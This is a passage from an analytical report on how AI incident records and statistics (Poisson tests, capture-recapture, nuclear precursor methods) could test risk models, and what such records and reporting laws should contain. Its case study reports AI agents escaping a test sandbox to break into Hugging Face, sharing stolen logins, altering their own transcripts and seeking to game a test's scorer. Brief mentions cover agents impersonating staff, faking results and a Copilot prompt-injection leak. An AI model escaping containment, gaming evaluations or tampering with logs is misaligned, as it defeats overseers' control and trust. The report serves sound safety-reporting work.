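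One well-documented case can be enough to justify adding to the list of ways that harm can start. In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff during evaluations run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety (AIID incident 1828). This incident is a good reason to include safety tests in models of loss of control, which might otherwise cover only accidents during normal use, even if nobody knows how often such incidents happen.

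Atherton's work on Kosovo also looks better from this point of view. It distorts comparisons between countries, but it preserves cases that the international press had largely ignored. Those cases may help election officials elsewhere recognise similar videos.

Readers still want incident rates from these databases. An AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a Guardian headline said a study had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale".

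When there isn't enough money to fix every problem, prevention also requires some idea of how often each one occurs. A company that knows of ten ways its AI agent can fail, and can afford to fix three, needs to know which cause the most harm. If it used the public databases to decide, it would tend to choose the failures that make the news.

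## How many incidents it takes to test a risk model

Testing a risk model would take time even with a database that captured every incident. Incidents happen partly by chance, so a tester has to wait until enough have occurred that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. That might take two weeks for a common type of fraud and centuries for a catastrophe.

### Telling four a year from two

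In a hypothetical example, one risk model predicts 4 serious AI-enabled break-ins a year at a country's hospitals, and another predicts 2. The hospitals report every break-in. If break-ins happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. One year of data is too little to reliably tell the models apart, because even if the true rate is 4, there is a 24% chance of seeing 2 or fewer break-ins.

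The tester compares the two models with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed count under the first model divided by its probability under the second. After n break-ins in T years, it is

**likelihood ratio = 2ⁿ / e²ᵀ**

Each break-in doubles the ratio, because it is twice as likely under the first model. Each year that passes divides the ratio by e², or about 7.4, because the first model predicts two more break-ins a year. Here are three possible results after four years:

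| Break-ins in four years | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 22 to 1 for the model that predicts 4 a year |
| 12 | 1.4 to 1 for the model that predicts 4 a year |
| 8 | 12 to 1 for the model that predicts 2 a year |

A ratio of 20 is a reasonable standard for strong evidence, since a tester who began undecided would end up about 95% sure. The time needed to reach it is easier to calculate with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. If the true rate is 4, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 4 × ln 2 − 2 = 0.77 a year on average, so it reaches 3.0 after about 3.9 years. If the true rate is 2, it falls by 2 − 2 × ln 2 = 0.61 a year on average, so it reaches −3.0, which is equally strong evidence for the lower rate, after about 4.9 years.

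Those times are averages. A tester who looks once, after 3.9 years, has only about an even chance of finding a ratio of 20 if the true rate is 4. A 90% chance requires waiting about 12 years.

The wait depends heavily on how much the two models disagree. If the rival model predicted 3 a year instead of 2, the average wait would be about 20 years. If it predicted 0.4, about six months would be enough. The wait is also longer if break-ins aren't independent. If they always came in pairs because criminals used each software flaw twice, there would be half as many independent events and the test would take twice as long.

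### Scoring predictions

Forecasters get the same result from the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two models' total scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 20 corresponds to a lead of 3.0.

The Brier score, a popular alternative, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is less suitable for rare harms. Suppose one model gives an attack a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and the attack happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same (0.998 and 0.980), although the second model gave the attack ten times the probability. The second model's logarithmic score is better by 2.3.

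Backtesting can save years of waiting. An analyst can fit a risk model to records up to 2022 and score it on 2023, then refit it with the 2023 records added and score it on 2024. But someone who tries twenty versions and publishes the one with the best score has in effect used the test years for fitting.

The tester also needs an agreed record of what happened. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that damage estimates can differ widely between sources. Suppose a risk model gives a 90% range of $50 million to $200 million for a year's losses. If the police estimate $80 million and a security company estimates $300 million, the model passes on the police figure and fails on the company's. The tester should therefore choose the source before seeing either estimate.

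### When part of the record is missing

Suppose only 25% of break-ins enter the record, and everyone knows this. The two models then predict 1 and 0.5 reports a year. The test takes four times as long, averaging about 15.5 years if the true rate is 4 break-ins a year and 19.5 years if it is 2.

If nobody knows the reporting probability, waiting for more reports won't show how many break-ins occur. Three reports a year would fit 4 break-ins with 75% reporting and 12 break-ins with 25% reporting equally well. A century of reports would give a good estimate of the product of the two numbers, 3, but not of either number. If the reporting probability could be either 25% or 50%, it may even be impossible to tell a model that predicts 4 break-ins a year from one that predicts 2, since 4 break-ins with 25% reporting and 2 with 50% reporting both produce one report a year.

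Reporting can also change from year to year. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes two studies of collisions with animals. In one, researchers deleted records at random and found that their statistical conclusions held until about 70% of the records were gone. In the other, researchers found that a reporting policy had cut North Dakota's recorded counts far below that level. An analyst who didn't know about such a policy might think the roads had become safer.

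Changes in reporting could push the number of recorded AI incidents up or down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that growing public attention leads people to report more incidents to the AI Incident Database, while the press loses interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. The paper says the loss of press interest probably has the larger effect.

### Estimating the missing part

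Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, can estimate the reporting probability from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the police list 40 break-ins, insurers list 60, and 20 are on both lists. The insurers recorded half of the break-ins the police know about. If they also recorded half of all the others, their 60 break-ins are half of the total, which is 120.

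*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, names the two assumptions that fail most often, one of which is that the lists are independent. If the police tell insurers about cases, the overlap between their lists will be too large and the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both gather news reports, so the two are not independent and make a poor pair. An incident that no journalist hears about will probably be missing from both.

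The other assumption is that every incident has the same chance of appearing on a list. Suppose there are 50 large break-ins and 500 small ones, and each list has an 80% chance of including any given large one and a 4% chance of including any given small one. Each list will have about 60 entries, and about 33 will be on both. The formula gives an estimate of about 110 break-ins, when there were 550.

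More elaborate versions can account for the size of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) did this for deaths at sea, and estimated that the records of the UN's migration agency include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. This suggests that larger disasters are more likely to be recorded. If an AI modeller knew the reporting probability that well, the remaining uncertainty would be a factor of about 1.4, which is small enough to distinguish a prediction of 4 a year from one of 2. But the study warns that a stable overall share can hide changes in who gets counted, and that sources may define incidents differently.

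An audit can estimate the reporting probability without two independent lists. Investigators could search the complete logs of a random sample of hospitals and check how many of the break-ins they find were already on record. If they find 40 and 10 were on record, the reporting probability is about 25%, though with so few cases it could be from about 14% to 40%. Three reports a year would then mean between 7.5 and 21 break-ins a year. Ten times as many cases would narrow this range to between 10 and 14. The method assumes that the investigators notice every break-in and that the sampled hospitals are typical.

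Researchers have done a similar check on road injuries by comparing hospital and police records. *Counting the Uncounted* cites a French study that linked records for 59,714 casualties and found that police had reported 37.7%. In Queensland, about two thirds of road-crash injuries had no matching police record. Road crashes are easy to notice, so without an audit it would be optimistic to assume that AI incidents are more likely to be reported.

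Surveys can reach victims who never told anyone. A researcher can ask a random sample of people whether they lost money to a fraud and whether they reported it. The answers are useful only if victims remember the fraud, are willing to admit to it and can tell whether AI was involved. The harm also has to be common. If one person in 10,000 suffers a certain fraud each year, most surveys of 5,000 people will include no victims from the past year.

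Without any of these checks, an analyst can still calculate bounds. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far the missing cases could change the result. Suppose 30% of recorded failures caused harm and half of all failures went unrecorded. The share of all failures that caused harm could be as low as 15%, if none of the unrecorded ones did, or as high as 65%, if all of them did. If 90% went unrecorded, the range is 3% to 93%, which rules out very little.

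### Events that have never happened

A record with no disasters can still give us an upper limit on their probability. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of a disaster each year. The chance of getting through 300 independent system-years without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 system-years pass without a disaster, we can say with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of system-years. To lower the limit to 0.1%, we would need 3,000 system-years without a disaster.

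The 300 system-years can be 300 systems watched for a year or 30 watched for ten years, but the systems have to be comparable and independent. Frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions well. If 300 companies use the same AI model and it has a dangerous flaw, they may all be safe until somebody finds the flaw and then all be in danger at once, so they are closer to one system than to 300. If ten developers each ran one separate frontier system, 300 system-years would take 30 years, and by then the early systems would be obsolete.

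Years without a disaster are better evidence against very high risk estimates. If a risk model gives a particular disaster a 20% chance of happening each year, the chance of 14 years in a row without one is about 4%. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their risk. That bound applies to the conditions of those years, and AI may be changing those conditions.

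### Precursors

Analysts can count precursors before a disaster happens. Suppose a database contains 20 cases in which an AI-enabled attack got into a power company's control system but caused no blackout. If each had a 1% chance of becoming a major blackout, we would expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 major blackouts.

The 1% chance that a precursor leads to a blackout usually comes from the risk model. If the true figure were 5%, we would expect one blackout in 20 precursors, but there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 82%. Twenty precursors without a blackout therefore favour 1% over 5% by only about 2.3 to 1. To show by counting alone that the figure is below 1%, the analyst would need about 300 precursors without a blackout, by the rule of three.

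The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest experience with this method. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. A review group had already recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors using the methods of the first big reactor risk study (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

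The programme's analysts start with the reports of unusual events that nuclear plants must file by law. They screen out the minor ones and place the rest in an event tree, which maps the ways a first problem could lead to core damage. Then they treat the failures that happened as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is broken. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the operators then have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000.

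When equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the basic threshold for a precursor as one in a million, though the threshold can be higher for events such as a reactor shutdown. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or above and "significant" at one in 1,000 or above.

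The first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, or about 15 a year. From these, the analysts estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors, or 29 a year, but the estimated accident rate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Anyone looking only at the number of precursors would have concluded that the risk was rising. Sattison attributes the lower accident rate to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

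The latest decade had far fewer precursors, with 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. In 2024, the plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC identified ten precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times the average risk of the others. A reporting system for AI that caught 72 of 74 precursors but missed the worst two would look excellent but miss most of the risk.

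Even for reactors, the accident record is a weak test of the estimated probabilities. A fleet of 100 reactors completes 1,000 reactor-years in a decade. If none of them suffers core damage, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is too high to rule out even the estimate for the 1970s.

Precursors can also be used to check a risk model for missing paths. Sattison points out that if an important event doesn't fit anywhere in the event trees, the model may be inadequate. In 1990, analysts found 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they considered impractical to analyse or lacked information about. An AI modeller could run this check with only a few incidents, because one event that fits no path is enough to show that a path is missing.

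The NRC also has advantages that AI researchers lack. It has inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance with the reporting law as "virtually absolute". He still advises against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's older reports, because the selection rules and risk models kept changing.

### When the data go out of date

The waiting times above assume a steady rate, which is unrealistic for AI. In 2025, Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities in its evaluations had doubled in six months. If they kept doubling at that pace, they would grow about 200-fold in the 3.9 years it takes to distinguish 4 break-ins a year from 2. Use can change quickly too. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment of self-driving cars grew roughly a hundredfold in about a decade.

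Some data are already months old when they enter a database. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, the average reporting delay was 170 days, nearly as long as Anthropic's doubling time.

To estimate uplift, modellers need to know how often attackers succeed without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this rate to become harder to measure as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see. Nobody can collect more records from before AI became common, and the existing ones may be out of date.

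One remedy is to give old incidents less weight. If this year's data count in full, last year's count half, the year before's a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two years' worth of data, however long the record. For the hospital models, the evidence would level off on average at about 5 to 1 if the true rate is 4, and would rarely reach 20 to 1. Discounting works much better for a bank with hundreds of AI-enabled frauds a year, because two years of data are more than it needs.

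Another remedy is to keep all the data and model a trend. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a trend can be right even if the reporting probability is unknown, as long as that probability is stable. If 25% of incidents enter the record every year and reports double, incidents have doubled. Murray and colleagues suggest a test of this kind. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damages by ten but yearly damages don't visibly change, something in the model needs review.

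Trends estimated from only a few incidents are unreliable. If there are 2 incidents in one year and 8 two years later, the underlying rate may have quadrupled, but the 95% range runs from a slight fall to a 39-fold rise. With 200 and 800 incidents, the range is about 3.5-fold to 4.7-fold. A fitted trend can also fail without warning when a new AI system makes a different kind of attack possible, or when defenses improve.

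The third approach is to test the steps of an attack separately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. A company can measure the chance of failure from its own tests, or from logs of failures it caught in time, without waiting for harm to occur. Estimates for some steps also stay accurate longer than others. The share of staff who click on a bad link may change little in a year in which AI systems become much better at finding software flaws. For steps that change quickly, researchers can repeat a controlled trial with each new AI system, which they can't do with real attacks.

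Testing each step separately doesn't test how the steps combine, because the same skill may determine whether an attacker succeeds at several of them. Checking the model's overall estimate therefore requires data on some complete attacks.

Researchers also have to choose how narrowly to define each step. Sattison describes this problem for reactors. If a risk model is too specific to one plant, analysts have too few data to evaluate events with confidence, and if it is too general, they learn little from the data. The NRC's early analysts grouped similar plants into classes. AI researchers could likewise group systems with similar abilities and tool access, though they would have to redraw the groups more often.

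For common harms, a trend is probably the best choice, because it uses all the data and there are enough incidents to show when it stops holding. For rare harms, testing the steps is the only approach of the three that gives results before the data go out of date.

The workshop participants sensibly wanted modellers to revise a risk model whenever the evidence changes substantially, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system. But each revised version starts with no track record. Modellers can partly make up for this by keeping the old versions unchanged and continuing to score them. If the old version keeps scoring better than the new one, the revision was a mistake.

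### What incident data could test within a few years

The table applies the Poisson calculation to several kinds of harm. All the rates are invented, and the times assume that every incident is recorded. If only 25% are recorded, and that share is known, the times quadruple.

| Harm | What two rival risk models predict per year | Average wait if the higher rate is right | Average wait if the lower rate is right |
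| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled frauds at one bank | 400 and 200 | 2 weeks | 2½ weeks |
| Self-driving car collisions in one state | 100 and 80 | 15 months | 17 months |
| Major AI-run break-ins, tenfold disagreement | 4 and 0.4 | 6 months | 13 months |
| Major AI-run break-ins, twofold disagreement | 4 and 2 | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | 0.01 and 0.001 | 210 years | 450 years |

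Fraud and phishing are the best candidates for testing a risk model. Banks and email providers see enough cases to do this within months, even with poor reporting, if they audit what fraction of cases get reported and record the number of attempts and whether AI was involved. Risk models for self-driving cars can already be tested in California, where companies must report both collisions and miles driven.

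Major cyberattacks are in between. There may be only a few documented cases a year, so if reporting is good, incident data could settle tenfold disagreements within a few years. The data are unlikely to settle twofold disagreements before AI has changed too much for the answer to matter. Settling the tenfold ones may still be useful, since a government deciding whether to require a costly safeguard often needs to know only whether the risk is closer to one attack a year or to ten.

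For catastrophes, incident data can test the early steps in a risk model, reveal paths the model is missing, and rule out the most extreme estimates. Even with perfect reporting, the data can't distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 0.1% one soon enough to help a policymaker.

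## What a useful incident record contains and how it is collected

Even a thousand incident records can't test a risk model if they leave out what the model predicts. The fictitious phishing log didn't record who wrote each message, and that omission alone made two very different networks impossible to tell apart. Records of AI incidents need many more details than authorship, and most of them are in company logs that outsiders never see.

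### Ten fields and what they are for

A record that serves every part of the risk equation would need about ten fields:

| Field | What to record | What a risk model uses it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | The exact AI model, its settings and any recent changes | Choosing the right test scores and grouping similar incidents |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, off or missing, and which failed | The chance that a defence stops a step |
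| Tools and permissions | What the system could reach, and what its owner allowed | Which steps were possible |
| Activity logs | Inputs, outputs and actions, or where investigators can find them | Checking the other fields |
| Sequence of steps | Each step, with its time | The chance of each step, given the earlier ones |
| Where the event stopped | The last completed step, and what ended the event | Counting failures as well as successes |
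| AI's contribution | What AI did, what people did, and what people could have done without AI | Uplift |
| Harm | Its type and size, with a range | Harm per success |
| Exposure | The number of attempts or the amount of use behind the incident | Frequency |
| Evidence | A source and a level of confidence for each entry | How much weight to give the record |

Each field in an incident record needs its own evidence, because a news report can be reliable about the date of a fraud but vague about the loss. Each field also needs an "unknown" option. When Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry, they found no information about how any safeguards performed in the sources for 390 of their 487 records. An analyst who took missing information to mean that there was no working safeguard would have concluded that at least 80% of the incidents lacked one.

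Existing schemes cover different parts of this list. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe the information investigators need to determine why an agent caused harm. The cause might be in the system, such as bad training data, or in its surroundings, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page. It might also be what they call a cognitive error, such as overlooking an important input, though they don't claim that AI thinks like a person. In their scheme, the incident report includes the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The developer keeps the full log, including the model's written reasoning, and shares it with investigators on request.

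The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant to let countries report incidents in the same way. The OECD cut 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of which are mandatory. Sidhu and colleagues found that the framework puts more emphasis on how people were using the system. It covers the system's autonomy, whether several systems interacted, whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses.

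Kumar and colleagues worked from public sources, which limited what they could record. Their registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

The 2025 demonstration in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data shows why the missing details matter. Ezell and colleagues point out that public information doesn't explain why the attack worked. The underlying model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Microsoft's fix might address only one of these faults, so a modeller needs the logs to estimate the attack's chance of success after the fix.

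Neither the registry nor the list by Ezell and colleagues includes exposure. Usually only the company that runs the system can supply it.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. An outside account came out the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Together, the two reports fill in most of the record:

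| Field | Entry | Unknown or disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model's exact version |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. The network isolation was on and failed. | OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack. METR's remit didn't include checking OpenAI's report. |
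| Tools and permissions | A working computer environment and a shared service for installing software | The full permissions, which varied between tasks |
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, all of which METR received | A small fraction of the activity is missing, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. |
| Sequence of steps | Agents set up a message board and got online (8 July), shared other people's login details (10 July), ran code at Hugging Face (11 July) and had administrator-level access by 12 July. | Where the incident begins, since OpenAI traces similar behaviour to May |
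| Where the event stopped | Inside Hugging Face's production systems, on 13 July | Why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July |
| AI's contribution | Agents planned and carried out the attack with no human attacker. | Their aim |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 "workers" that serve data sets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. | The cost in money |
| Exposure | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. | The exact number launched |
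| Evidence | OpenAI's logs, METR's review of them, and login details that matched Hugging Face's own findings | METR didn't examine how OpenAI responded. |

Accounts differ on the agents' aim. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data sets. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR has the better evidence because it had the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its actions. The difference matters for prevention because taking the answers off the internet would remove the aim Fortune described but not the one METR described.

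METR also found that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat. This is a good reason to add a node for impossible tasks to a loss-of-control risk model. But a modeller would need to know how many agents with impossible tasks didn't cheat, and how many with possible tasks did, to fill in its probability table.

The exposure figure can also be misleading. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 99,000, then between 0.7% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. But the agents shared information and assigned each other work, so their 700 decisions weren't independent, and a risk model that predicts incidents should count the attack once.

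### From first alert to published record

A company that logs every alert, along with its reason for dismissing any of them, can at least find the pattern later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, but resumed its cyber tests two days later.

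Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies made the connection by comparing their records, which would have been much harder if either had kept poor records.

The next step is to preserve the logs. OpenAI kept a copy of the storage from the service it shut down on 5 July. But the agents had researched how to change their own transcripts, and some succeeded on a small scale. Companies should therefore store at least one copy of the logs where the agents can't alter it.

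OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July. An early notice can't explain much, so the European Commission's reporting template starts with broad questions and leaves the root cause to a final report. Even simple fields need definitions, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't define an incident's "end date". For this incident, it could be 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended; 20 July, when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym; or 29 July, when OpenAI shut down another model from the same family.

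METR expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation but returned twice, partly because the transcripts it first received were incomplete. OpenAI then provided a fuller set.

Two people should then code the incident without seeing each other's answers. A second reviewer checked every record in the Agent Incident Registry, but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't measure agreement. Coders of the Hugging Face incident would probably agree that the agents acted and that the harm was real, but they might disagree about autonomy. Kumar and colleagues call the Replit agent that deleted a database semi-autonomous because it was working on a task a user had given it. OpenAI's agents also had assigned tasks, but nobody assigned or approved what they did at Hugging Face. The coders would also have to decide how to record an event on 26 May, when agents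 used other people's login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this event to the July attack, so it should probably have its own record, linked to the record of the attack.

Before release, an editor removes private and dangerous details, most of which a risk modeller doesn't need. For example, "Gained administrator-level access by 12 July" is enough to estimate the chance of that step, whereas the commands the attacker used would mainly help another attacker. Kumar and colleagues publish only short quotations from their sources and no new attack code.

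Published records will still contain mistakes. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first notice, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that corrections should work this way because readers can see what the company knew at each point. Dated corrections are especially useful for backtesting, since a tester has to exclude anything people learned after the cut-off date.

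### Counting failures and ordinary use

We know about the warning signs at OpenAI because investigators looked back after a break-in. If researchers look for precursors only in the history of disasters, every precursor they find will appear to lead to disaster. Suppose a company gets 200 similar alerts a year and one of them, or 0.5%, precedes a break-in. Researchers who study only the break-in will see one alert and one disaster. To estimate the true share, they need a sample of all the alerts, including those that led to nothing. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for this.

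Total use is the easiest part to measure, because a company can count sessions automatically without storing what users wrote. Failed attempts require sampling. In an invented example, a company's customers run 10 million agent sessions a month, and its monitoring software flags 2,000 as possible attempts to break into other computers. Reviewers check a random sample of the flagged sessions and another of the rest:

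| | Sessions | Reviewed | Real attempts found | Estimated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 9,998,000 | 5,000 | 1 | about 2,000 |

Most of the attempts may therefore be in sessions that the software didn't flag. But that estimate is based on a single case, and its 95% range is about 50 to 11,000. Reviewers can narrow the range by focusing on the sessions that could do damage. If only 100,000 of the unflagged sessions had tools that could reach other companies' systems, and reviewers checked 5,000 of those and found no attempts, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 60 attempts in those 100,000 sessions.

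Each record must include its chance of selection. In the table, one reviewed session from the flagged group stands for four sessions, and one from the other group stands for about 2,000. An analyst who pooled the 201 attempts without weighting them would think the software had caught nearly all attempts. Reviewers should also note how far each attempt got, which would give modellers the data on failed attempts that public databases lack. Severe incidents are too rare for random sampling, so the company should record every one it finds. Even then, reviewers who look at one session at a time could miss an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts.

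### Privacy, secrets and blame

Activity logs contain people's messages, files and browsing history. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that others had tried to anonymise.

Deleting logs quickly protects users but destroys evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack 73 days after the earliest related behaviour in its report, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the logs of that behaviour before OpenAI made the connection. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a short time by default and longer for riskier uses,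 such as agents that handle money, even if nobody has reported an incident.

Trade secrets limit what investigators can publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR and OpenAI had agreed that the public report would say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't find a way to describe. Readers can't check the missing material, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of whether it matters.

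Companies may also avoid keeping detailed records because these could be used against them in court. Ezell and colleagues propose confidential reporting channels and clearer legal rules. Confidentiality and goodwill help investigators gain access, but they can also affect what the investigators write. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, although it stands by its conclusions.

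Even with full access, investigators can't always tell whether AI caused or assisted an event. Kumar and colleagues flag the doubtful cases and recalculate their results. Of the records in which they judged that an agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Without the doubtful cases, the share is 32%. Reassigning the doubtful cases to make the share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%. A modeller can test a risk model against both ends of such a range. If the model passes at both ends, the doubtful cases don't change the result. If it passes at only one, they are worth investigating further.

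### Why borrowed reporting methods fit badly

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". General AI incident reports leave out the attacker. None of the OECD's 29 fields focuses on who attacked a system or what weaknesses the attacker could exploit.

Cybersecurity reports cover attacks, but they usually describe a flaw in one piece of software, which its maker can fix before the details become public. Many AI weaknesses affect almost every model and have no reliable fix. For instance, someone who can tamper with training data can damage many kinds of model. Another report of such a weakness adds little, and delaying publication doesn't help if no fix exists when the delay ends. Small variations on an attack could also produce too many incidents for a company's engineers, lawyers and press officers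 to work through each one.

Bieringer and colleagues would instead record which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, which a risk model also needs. They suggest that companies publish harmful inputs in batches, to spread the burden and give developers time to prepare. If an AI model is secret, investigators could reproduce the failure on a public one. This works only if the investigators have identified the real cause of the failure, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be hard or impossible.

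Their argument concerns attacks on AI systems, so it applies only partly to crimes in which AI is the attacker's tool. The Hugging Face incident is outside its scope, because the AI agents were the attackers, but the incident suggests that "doomed to fail" is too strong. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting worked well for the software flaws that the agents exploited. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's developer and helped test the fixes, and at least one flaw received a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue. That process had no place for the agents' behaviour, which no software update at another company could fix. An AI incident record could link to the CVE entry for the software flaw and use its own fields for everything else.

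### What an investigation costs

METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI gave it free use of OpenAI's AI models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The three investigators relied on AI because the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long. Reading them at an hour each would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. METR warns that the AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable.

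Established reporting systems can run on far fewer resources if they collect less information. CVE, which dates from 1999, still depends on unpaid volunteers to submit flaws, according to Bieringer and colleagues. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that AI incident databases also relied on volunteers and private donations. Editors at one of them, AIAAIC, detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish each case using only public reports. Volunteers can maintain a catalogue this way, but they can't get a company's logs or spend weeks analysing them. Relying on voluntary reports also lowers data quality. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

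A sensible compromise is to keep a short record of every incident and investigate only some in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track all such incidents and examine the worst ones closely. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Investigating all 44 at $400,000 each would cost about $18 million, though most would probably need less than the Hugging Face case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is similarly selective with the reports nuclear plants file.

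Investigators should also randomly select a few incidents that seem minor, because nobody can reliably tell at the time which ones really are. On-call staff at OpenAI thought the alert on 27 June was too unimportant to stop a test, so it would probably not have been on a list of the worst incidents.

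## Who could collect and maintain the records

The company that runs an AI system usually has the best evidence of what went wrong, and it often has good reasons to keep that evidence private. An outside record keeper therefore needs either the legal power to demand it or a way to get it voluntarily. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed to it. Europe and two American states have chosen to require disclosure by law, although much of what they require hasn't taken effect yet.

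### What the law requires

These are the main reporting duties as of December 2026:

| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
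| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
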